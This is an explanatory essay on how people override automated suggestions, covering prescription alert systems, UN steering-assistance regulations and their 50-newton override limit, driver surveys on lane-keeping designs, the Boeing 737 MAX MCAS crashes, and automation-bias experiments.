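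*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks prescriptions against a set of rules at a Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders. At one level of warning, a doctor can insist on a flagged prescription by writing down a reason, and the software then sends it to a pharmacist if one is online. If the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the hospital issues the prescription. Time ran out in 295 of 1,384 reviews, or about one in five, and 221 of those prescriptions went through. The software treats silence as approval, but while some of the pharmacists may have been content to let the prescription go, others may have been busy with another one.

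### Soft stops and hard stops

Prescribing software can interrupt a doctor with a soft stop, which she can dismiss, or a hard stop, which she can't. The Shanghai hospital uses both. Its software flagged 123,914 of about 2.6 million prescriptions in 2024 and sorted them into three levels. Doctors could ignore a reminder, and the system stopped only 1% of the prescriptions at that level. A warning required them to revise the prescription or give a reason, and it stopped 54%. At the mandatory level they had to revise, and the system stopped 97%.

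Some levels were harder to refuse than others, but the hospital had also assigned different problems to each level, and doctors responded to some problems much more readily than others. The system stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but under 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. A doctor can quickly correct a dose, but has probably chosen the drug deliberately. One group of alerts made up 37% of all the prescriptions stopped that year, and most of that group came from a single revised rule about the dose of a nasal spray for children aged 3 to 11. Tang and colleagues measured whether doctors gave way to the rules, which doesn't tell us how often the rules were right.

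A randomised trial published in 2010 by Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gives better evidence about the effect of the stop itself. The trial concerned prescribing warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and it randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to a "nearly hard stop" or to standard practice. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, a clinician who met the nearly hard stop had to call the pharmacy to continue.

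The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the nearly-hard-stop group, 111 of 194 alerts succeeded (57%), compared with 20 of 148 in the control group (14%). At the control group's rate, only about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded, so the stronger design prevented roughly 85 more orders.

It also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm, but the university's review board ended the trial after six months because of the delays.

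The counts of 85 prevented orders and four delays do not show whether the board was too cautious. Most patients who receive both drugs would not have a serious bleed, and the trial did not measure how many bleeds the alert prevented. Depending on how dangerous the prevented orders were, the four known delays could matter more than those orders or much less. The trial does establish that making an alert harder to refuse can change behaviour a great deal, and that some of the people it stops will have been right.

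Doctors may override alerts often even when doing so takes effort. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (2015) describes a hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist, who explained the danger before giving them a password that changed every day. The doctors still overrode 65% of the alerts, knowing what they were overriding. The procedure prevented careless dismissals, but it must also have used a lot of doctors' and pharmacists' time on prescriptions that went ahead anyway.

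Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a programmed rate, often combine the two types of stop. The hospital sets limits for each drug. A nurse who enters a rate above the soft limit sees a warning and can confirm the rate, but above the hard limit she has to change it before the pump will run under that drug's settings. Suppose the usual rate is 10 millilitres an hour, the soft limit is 15 and the hard limit is 50. If she types 100 instead of 10, she has to correct it. If she types 18, she may have made a slip or have an unusual patient, so the pump warns her and lets her decide.

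A hard stop makes sense when practically no patient could need the blocked action. The drug combination in the Pennsylvania trial did not meet that standard, since some patients needed the treatment immediately. Because clinicians can't override a hard stop, the hospital has to set the right limit in advance for every patient, including those whose circumstances nobody anticipated.

### How often do doctors override alerts, and are they right?

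Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and calculated a pooled override rate of 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. The review is a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), also covered other types of alert and found override rates from 46% to 96%.

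Estimates of how many of these overrides were justified vary much more. The 2020 review found that evaluators judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and between 0% and 95% of overrides of drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share judged inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%. Evaluators within the same study usually agreed closely, so the spread probably comes from differences in the hospitals, their alerts and the researchers' criteria.

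*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) looked at primary care practices whose software had already filtered out many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers then reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. They judged 68% appropriate, a surprisingly good result for the people who dismissed the most warnings. The remaining third included drug combinations that could cause heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

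An override also doesn't always mean that the doctor ignored the advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27%). If they did what they said, about 60% of these overrides followed the software's recommendation in some form. But a listed reason takes only a second to click, and clicking it doesn't prove that anyone monitored the patient or adjusted the dose.

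Override rates, whether high or low, are therefore a poor measure of safety. A low rate might mean that the alerts are good or that doctors obey bad ones. Patient outcomes would be more useful, but only five of the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured them. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patient outcomes as unproven.

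### Why a sensitive alert can be wrong most of the time

Suppose one order in every 1,000 is dangerous, and the software detects 95% of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 orders, 100 are dangerous, and the software catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe orders. Less than 2% of the alerts a doctor sees are therefore for dangerous orders.

In general, the share of alerts that are right is

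P = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the proportion of orders that are dangerous, s is the proportion of those that the software detects, and f is the proportion of safe orders that it wrongly flags. When p is very small, f matters far more than s. Even perfect detection would only raise the share of correct alerts from 1.9% to 2.0%. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect:

| Safe orders wrongly flagged | Alerts per 100,000 orders | Alerts that are right |
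|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 195 | 49% |

At the 5% rate, a doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 98% of the time, but she lets through all 95 dangerous orders that the software caught. If she read each alert for 30 seconds, she would find one dangerous order for about every 27 minutes of reading.

Alert fatigue is a learned habit of dismissing alerts, usually explained by how many of them have been false or trivial. It is different from bodily tiredness, though a tired doctor may find the habit harder to resist. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the true ones.

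A doctor who reads every alert carefully would still override most of them if most were wrong, so a high override rate alone doesn't demonstrate alert fatigue. Evidence of fatigue would be doctors responding less often to good alerts as bad ones accumulate. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study in which British nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more than those who received fewer than 10. That fits with fatigue, but the nurses rated their own vigilance, and busier shifts might have produced both the extra alerts and the extra overrides.

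Doctors can keep responding to an alert for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined a warning that appeared only for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for this type of painkiller, but only 40% for patients with one. This difference looks more like judgement than habit, although a drug that a patient has tolerated so far may still harm them.

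### Sending fewer alerts and grading them

Hospitals should probably begin by removing false alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system, cut the number of alerts by 75% and found that clinicians accepted it better.

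Sometimes a few rules cause many of the false alerts. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), one combination of two blood thinners produced half of the alerts that a large hospital classed as "very severe". Other false alerts came from checking for interactions over too long a period or leaving out patient information, such as heart-rhythm measurements. Software that used this information could remove false alerts without missing more real dangers.

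Stricter alert rules usually miss some dangerous orders. Suppose a broad alert detects 95 of 100 dangerous orders but doctors heed only one in ten of its warnings, while a narrow alert detects 60 and doctors heed six in ten. The broad alert prevents about 10 dangerous orders and the narrow one prevents 36. The narrow alert is better here only because doctors heed it more often. If they heeded only one in ten of its warnings too, it would prevent six.

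Some developers use machine learning to suppress the alerts that a particular doctor tends to dismiss. I expect this to reduce annoyance, but it has an obvious weakness.

 If a doctor has been dismissing good alerts out of habit, software trained on her responses will learn to hide them.

Grading alerts by urgency lets a hospital reserve interruptions for serious dangers and show minor ones in the margin of the screen. But the grades have to be credible. At the hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, prescribers overrode 88% of the alerts graded "very severe". Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3% of cases, which suggests that most of these alerts were graded too high.

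According to the 2026 review that cites the British nurses, graded alerts, required justifications and machine-learning suppression have each proved feasible in single-site studies. But a remedy can be feasible at one hospital without making patients safer there or elsewhere.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Software can also withhold its advice until the operator has recorded her own answer. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time, the software does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she answers first, they will agree in 78 of 100 cases, and they will be right in 98% of the cases where they agree. She can then spend her effort on the other 22. If she sees the advice first and adopts it, they will always agree, so their agreement is no evidence that the advice is right.

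The benefit depends on what the doctor does when she and the software disagree. If she always sticks to her first answer, she gains nothing from the advice, even though the software is right in 13 or 14 of the 22 disputed cases in this example. She also has to judge all 100 cases independently. If each one takes two minutes, that is more than three hours, which may be most of the time the software was supposed to save.

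Prescribing alerts already work in roughly this order, because the doctor chooses a drug before the warning appears. This protects her from simply copying the software, but it may also partly explain the high override rates, since she has already made up her mind and following the alert would mean redoing the work.

A related approach is to withhold the advice. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, discuss a randomised crossover study from 2023 in which AI advice improved clinicians' accuracy and speed overall but also misled them into some errors. The researchers reported that suppressing the AI's output reduced those errors. But to withhold advice selectively, a designer needs a way to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

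### Showing uncertainty

If the software can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, it could show the estimate to the operator. A probability is only useful alongside the costs of each mistake. Let H be the harm from ignoring a correct alert and C the cost of obeying a false one. The doctor should heed the alert if the probability that it is right is greater than

C / (C + H)

If a serious bleed is 100 times as bad as needlessly changing an antibiotic, the threshold is about 1%. The alert in the earlier example would then be worth heeding, even though it was right only 1.9% of the time. If the bleed is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is almost 5%, and the doctor should usually dismiss the same alert.

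A display that showed only "2% likely" might encourage a clinician to dismiss a warning that she should follow. Showing the possible harm and its severity as well would help, but the display would take longer to read. The estimate also has to be accurate for patients like the one she is treating, because a precise number based on different kinds of patients could be more persuasive than a vague warning without being more reliable.

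Software can express uncertainty without numbers by offering several possible answers. Janhonen and colleagues describe a study of doctors reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). An incorrect automated diagnosis made the doctors less accurate, and the researchers recommended showing several candidate diagnoses instead of one. A list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, and the doctor has to choose from it to accept the advice. But she also has more wrong answers to rule out, so the design works better when the reading can wait a few minutes.

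## How easy is it to override, and what happens next?

A driver who has noticed a suggestion and judged it wrong still has to override it. To guarantee that she can, Abbink and colleagues proposed in their 2011 review that guidance forces stay below the maximum a human can generate.

If steering guidance is too strong to overpower, the driver can refuse it only indirectly, such as by finding the off switch. But making the guidance weak enough to overpower isn't sufficient. Drivers in Griffiths and Gillespie's study could overpower the guidance, yet they still hit more obstacles with it than without it.

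A driver may be strong enough to resist the automation's force without doing so. If she relaxes or goes along with it, she isn't overriding anything. Abbink and colleagues expected that people would catch the automation's errors more easily if they could feel what it was doing, but acknowledged that nobody had proved this.

"The maximum that a human can generate" also varies with the person and with whether she has one or both hands on the wheel. Regulators have instead chosen a fixed limit that most adults can manage easily.

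### The 50-newton limit

UN Regulation 79, which sets steering requirements for new vehicles in the countries that apply it, requires that the driver be able to override assisted steering at any time by a deliberate action. For several types of assistance, it also limits the force needed at the steering wheel to 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram object.

| Type of assistance | What it does | How testers check the limit |
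|---|---|---|
| Corrective steering | Steers a drifting car back into its lane | The driver tries to leave the lane, then pushes through the correction |
| Continuous lane keeping | Steers along the lane all the time | The driver lets the car steer itself round a bend, then takes the wheel and leaves the lane |
| Lane changing | Moves the car to the next lane after the driver indicates | The driver starts a lane change, then holds the wheel straight |
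| Emergency steering | Steers to avoid a collision | The manufacturer explains how it keeps the force within the limit |

On a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, the regulation's limit of 50 newtons corresponds to a torque of 9.5 N·m. Researchers usually study lane-keeping torques of 2 to 4 N·m, which a driver can override with only 11 to 21 newtons. The stiff guidance in the two-spring example is also within the limit, at about 37 newtons, though it removed two thirds of the steering from a driver who pushed no harder than usual. The regulation limits the force needed to override the guidance but doesn't limit this loss of steering.

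In the simulator experiment with the oncoming motorcycle, distracted drivers escaped safely more often with a 12 N·m motor than with a weaker one. But holding a wheel of this size against 12 N·m takes 63 newtons, which is more than the regulations allow. Regulators have in effect accepted less help in some real emergencies so that drivers can resist the motor when it reacts to a false one.

The test measures force under favourable conditions. The test driver knows that the system is about to act and that she has to overpower it, so she doesn't have to notice or judge anything. The bend in the lane-keeping test is also gentle, with a radius of about 1.4 kilometres at 110 km/h implied by the 2018 text. A manufacturer may design the system to steer round bends with a radius of little more than 300 metres at that speed. Manufacturers have to show in documents that the force limit holds in the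 rest of the operating range.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* lists the changes to Regulation 79 up to early 2023. Amendments clarified the wording on overriding and allowed testers to measure the force needed to override with a sensor in the car or an external device such as a steering robot. None of the summaries mentions a change to the force limit. A robot can measure the force more consistently than a person can, but its use also shows that the test depends little on what a human driver would do.

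The regulation also requires a corrective steering system to show a visual signal for at least a second whenever it intervenes. If it intervenes again within three minutes and the driver hasn't steered during the intervention, it must also sound a warning. The first time the system intervenes, the driver passing the cyclist might therefore get only a light on the dashboard, when she is probably looking at the road.

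Emergency steering must also pass a false-alarm test. Testers lay a thin plastic sheet, two metres long and 0.8 metres wide, in the car's path, and the system must not react to it. The test covers only this one mistake, and it doesn't check whether a driver could correct it.

### Allowing for the driver's reaction time

The newer *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations vehicle-rules body UNECE, covers systems that steer and control speed together for long periods. It keeps the 50-newton limit and also requires that the system's actions, including those caused by a failure, remain controllable for the driver. The manufacturer must take her potential reaction time into account.

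Suppose a system wrongly begins a lane change towards a car in the next lane. Under Regulation 171, designers should keep the extra sideways acceleration in a lane change to 1.5 m/s² or less. If the system reaches that limit in 0.3 seconds, the car moves a little over half a metre sideways in the first second and 1.4 metres in the first 1.5 seconds. The force needed to override is the same at both moments, but by the later one the car may be too close to the other for overriding to prevent a collision. The car is also still moving sideways, so the driver needs more time to bring it back.

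The regulation does not set one reaction time for every situation. Manufacturers can meet the requirement in several ways, such as limiting how sharply the system steers or monitoring the driver, and they must explain their approach to the approval authority. For lane changes, the system normally has to indicate for at least three seconds before the car crosses the lane marking, which gives an attentive driver some time to object. If the system asks the driver to confirm a manoeuvre, it must not go ahead without an answer, so the driver can refuse by doing nothing.

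How long an override takes also depends on where the driver's hands are. Under the original text of Regulation 171, the system has to ask her to put her hands back on the wheel once they have been off it for five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that she is still watching the road. The United Nations (2025) has since notified countries of amendments to the regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal that would let systems skip this request at up to 130 km/h on roads similar to motorways. Overriding the steering would still take no more than 50 newtons of force, but a driver with her hands in her lap would have to reach the wheel first.

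### Continue, pause or switch off

After an override, the assistance can carry on, stop for a while or switch off completely. Regulation 171 treats the car's main controls differently:

| What the driver does | What happens to the assistance |
|---|---|
| Steers | Her steering takes priority, and the system may stay active |
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control stops until she takes a separate action to resume it |
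| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control gives way, then resumes |

These rules make sense if drivers want different things when they brake, accelerate and steer. Someone who brakes hard has probably seen a danger and wouldn't want the car to speed up again as soon as she lifted her foot. Someone who accelerates to overtake may well want the car to return to her chosen speed afterwards. Steering is harder to interpret, since the driver could be avoiding a pothole or taking over because the system has misread the road.

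If the steering assistance stays on after an override, the driver can avoid a pothole and carry on with the same support. But if the system is following old lane markings through roadworks, she may have to keep correcting the same mistake. If an override switches the system off, she no longer has to correct it. She also has no help until she turns it back on, and she may not realise it is off. A system that pauses and resumes by itself saves her from restarting it, but she has to know when it will start steering again.

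Abbink and colleagues discuss a similar problem with using the indicator to turn off lane guidance. Drivers sometimes forget to indicate, so they may find the guidance unpredictable and annoying. If it stays off after the lane change, they also lose its benefits until they reactivate it.

Regulation 79 has a different rule for remote-controlled parking, where the driver may be standing outside the car. The car moves only while she operates the remote control and stops immediately if she lets go, so stopping it takes no strength. This works because the car is moving at little more than walking pace and stopping is nearly always safe. On a motorway, a car that stopped whenever its driver relaxed her grip would be dangerous.

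### Does switching off discourage drivers from steering?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, studied how owners respond to these designs. It calls steering assistance "cooperative" if it stays on while the driver steers within the lane. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the four systems in the study behaved as follows at the time:

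| System | When the driver steers within the lane | How steering support returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | Never stopped |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | Never stopped |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Stops | By itself, sometimes after a delay, once the driver has returned to the lane centre and stopped steering |
| Tesla Autopilot | Switches off | The driver turns it on again |

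Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of these cars between August 2023 and March 2024, with roughly equal numbers from each manufacturer. All drove at least once a week and used the system at least sometimes. To confirm that they knew the system, the researchers asked them to find three pieces of information on a picture of the dashboard display. Nearly 1,500 other people failed this task and could not take part.

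The owners watched three videos filmed from the driver's position in a car made by the same manufacturer as their own. In each, the automation steered the car in the left lane of a motorway. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup truck whose trailer touched the line between the lanes. In the last, the truck and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer to one side of the lane and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

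Each percentage below is an average across the owner groups for that type of design. The last column gives the adjusted comparison between cooperative systems and the others, with 95% confidence intervals. The researchers adjusted the hands comparison for how often people usually drove hands-free, and the steering comparison for what people said they would do without the automation.

| What owners said they would do | Support stops (Tesla, GM) | Support stays on (Ford, Nissan) | Owners whose support stays on were |
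|---|---|---|---|
| No hands on the wheel, clear road | 8% | 7.5% | 3% less likely (from 34% less to 41% more) |
| No hands, trailer on the line | 9% | 5.5% | 40% less likely (9% to 61%) |
| No hands, swerving trailer | 10% | 5% | 48% less likely (22% to 67%) |
| Steer to one side, clear road | 13.5% | 22% | 36% more likely (3% to 77%) |
| Steer to one side, trailer on the line | 30% | 38% | 26% more likely (8% to 45%) |
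| Steer to one side, swerving trailer | 33% | 42.5% | 29% more likely (12% to 46%) |

The reductions of 40% and 48% amount to about four or five drivers in every hundred, because few owners of any system planned to keep their hands off the wheel beside the trailer. That difference could still matter across millions of journeys if people behave as they say they would.

Mueller suggests that drivers become less willing to steer if they have to reactivate the system each time they do. Drivers would then have two reasons not to override, the effort of turning the wheel and the loss of help afterwards. The 50-newton limit applies only to the effort.

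The owners' beliefs complicate this explanation. After watching a demonstration of a car moving gently from side to side within its lane, most owners in every group thought their own system would stay on in that situation, so most Tesla and GM owners were wrong. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the design influences drivers implicitly. This is possible, since people can learn from experience that steering is a nuisance without being able to explain why. But the survey can't distinguish a learned habit from a difference between the people who buy each brand.

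Comparing each group with its own manual driving makes the pattern less clear. Beside the swerving trailer, 48% of Tesla owners and 45% of GM owners said they would steer to one side without the automation, but only 33% of each group said so with it on. Ford owners hardly changed (43% without it and 44% with it), but the figure for Nissan owners fell from 54% to 41%, even though their system, like Ford's, stays on. The two questions offered slightly different options, but leaving out the drivers who would have stayed behind the truck makes Nissan's drop larger. Cooperative steering may well help, but it can't fully explain the pattern.

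People in the survey also only watched a video and reported what they intended to do, so nobody measured their behaviour on a road. The automation in the videos didn't make a mistake, so the answers show how ready people were to get involved, not whether they would catch and correct a wrong suggestion. I think the result is a good reason to run a driving experiment in which the same people use both designs.

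The survey suggests that switching off doesn't reliably prevent mode confusion, where a driver mistakes whether the system is on or off, though preventing it is one argument for switching off. A Tesla owner who believes that the support is continuous might steer round a pothole, then relax and expect the car to follow the next bend, leaving nobody steering if she misses the signal that the system has switched off.

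Owners were just as confused about whether they could take their hands off the wheel. The Tesla and Nissan systems required hands on the wheel, yet 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or more. The GM and Ford systems allowed hands-free driving on some roads, but 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners thought their system wasn't designed for long periods of hands-free driving.

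Systems that stay on can also feel very different to drivers. Mueller and colleagues note that some resist the driver so strongly that people complain of fighting them. Some manufacturers let the resistance start high and then fall quickly as the driver keeps turning, which filters out accidental movements without making the driver fight the system throughout the manoeuvre. The survey did not measure resistance, so we can't tell from it whether a system that stays on and pushes hard is better than one that gives way and switches off.

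The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reached a similar view of Autopilot when it closed an investigation in April 2024. It found that Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, then deactivated, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Other companies' systems that it tested suspended lane centering while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. Manufacturers can change this behaviour with a software update, so the agency's findings and the IIHS classification may not describe cars on sale today.

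### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lane-keeping assistance turns the wheel the driver is holding, whereas automation on the Boeing 737 MAX moved a different part of the aircraft from the one the pilots were pulling on. Two of these aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

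MCAS issued commands, not suggestions. It didn't ask the pilots for consent or announce what it was about to do, and Boeing had left an explanation of it out of the pilots' manual. The pilots nevertheless had ways to oppose it:

| Pilot's action | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pull back on the control column | Raises the elevators, the hinged flaps on the stabiliser, which push the nose up | The stabiliser keeps moving, and the column gets heavier |
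| Press the electric trim switches on the column | Stops MCAS and moves the stabiliser back | MCAS can start again five seconds after the pilot lets go |
| Turn off the electric trim motor with the cutout switches | Stops MCAS from moving the stabiliser | The pilots have to move it by turning a wheel by hand |

On earlier 737s, pulling the control column against the electric trim stopped the trim. Boeing bypassed this feature for MCAS because the software was meant to lower the nose when a pilot might be pulling back. As a result, pulling back, the most natural way for a pilot to resist MCAS, no longer stopped it.

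The pilots' task also got harder with each repetition. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, over roughly ten seconds. If a pilot used the trim switches to reverse only 1.5 degrees after each activation, the stabiliser would be three degrees further towards nose-down after three activations than at the start, and the pilot would have to pull harder on the column just to keep the aircraft level. Higher airspeed further increases the force needed.

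Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the captain countered MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods. The force on the column rose to more than 100 pounds, or about 450 newtons. US certification rules allow up to 75 pounds for a brief pull with both hands.

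By the end of the accident the forces broke the strength rule, but they were not that high at the start. For several minutes the captain's override worked each time he used it, but MCAS kept undoing the result. To override it for good, he had to recognise the pattern and turn off the electric trim.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's safety assessment in September 2019. It reported that Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the unwanted stabiliser movement readily, counter it with the column, trim away the extra force and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure that included the cutout switches. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not reproduced the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the column also shook to warn of a stall and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different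 readings, so the pilots had to pick out one problem from among several alarms.

Earlier evidence indicated that the assumption was optimistic. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic.

The cutout switches could work. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, turned off the electric trim, and landed safely. A third pilot was in the cockpit and may have had more attention to spare for diagnosing the problem.

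The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but by then the stabiliser was well out of position and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel by hand against the force of the air. The flight data indicate that they then restored electric power to the trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The US safety board agreed that the software had played a central role, but objected that the Ethiopian final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, which included leaving the engines at take-off thrust. Both accounts can be true, because the crew let the aircraft fly at a speed that made the override harder, and the design relied on pilots to manage speed while handling a fault that nobody had prepared them for.

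Before US authorities allowed the MAX to fly passengers again in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep. It also limited the software so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column alone. This limit is essentially the rule that Abbink and colleagues proposed for guidance forces. It would have offered much less protection if MCAS could still activate repeatedly, because pilots might be strong enough to counter each activation but not all of them combined.

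## Do operators reject suggestions that are wrong?

The pilots in the 737 MAX crashes knew that something was wrong and tried to counter it. Many operators instead accept a wrong suggestion without noticing the problem.

### How people come to accept a wrong suggestion

A suggestion can replace the operator's own search for evidence. The driver passing the cyclist feels the wheel pull left, assumes the car has a reason and doesn't check the road again. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces this explanation to aviation research from the 1990s, which treated automation bias as a mental shortcut. People like to save effort, and following the machine takes less effort than looking for evidence.

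A suggestion can also direct the operator's attention. Software that marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray encourages the radiologist to study those areas, so she may miss a cancer elsewhere. Expectations can also change what people think they saw. In simulated flights run by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

Finally, an operator can follow a suggestion despite having already seen evidence against it. The driver sees the cyclist, feels the wheel pull towards him and concludes that the car must have detected an oncoming vehicle she missed. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias. In the weak form, the operator follows the machine without checking the evidence against it. Getting the driver to look may be enough to correct the weak form, but in the strong form she has already looked and needs a reason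 to trust what she saw over the car's suggestion.

Complacency is a related problem that affects monitoring rather than decisions. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how many malfunctions people detect when a task is automated with how many they detect when doing it by hand. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. McNeill wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He had stopped watching even though he had received no wrong suggestion, and such inattention does no harm until the automation fails silently.

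### The founding experiments

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that her group ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's job on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

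| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. The aid still improved performance overall. Judging from the totals, students gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer where it was wrong, than they would have without it. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it were wrong on more than about one event in five, although people would probably follow a worse aid less often.

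The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Although they expected errors, some left the checking to the aid, and those who followed more wrong instructions were more likely to say that it let them offload responsibility (a correlation of 0.66).

To find out whether people overlook the contradictory evidence or discount it, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario. The students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the scenario, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

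Participants mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, the gauges or the computer. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. The average was −0.01 among 69 students given a similar scenario about a car's warning system. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and preferring the aid.

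This is plausible, but the scenarios made the comparison very easy. Students had both pieces of evidence, an exact reliability for each, and nothing else to attend to. Pilots did much worse in a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues. When an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, 75% of the pilots did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

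### Experts and teams

In a 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap because both depend on where operators direct their attention. Both affect experts as well as novices. Practice alone does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and it is more likely when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps people analyse the situation.

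In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring the display. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than the students working alone. However, the co-pilot in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so could not watch the screen all the time. A second person whose only job was to check the aid might do better.

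The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps operators reject wrong suggestions. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make omission errors. Pilots who gain experience with a reliable system may learn how to recognise a fault, but they may also learn that faults are rare.

### Wrong advice in medicine

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on healthcare, gives the best-known estimate of the harm from wrong medical advice. It pooled four studies and found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

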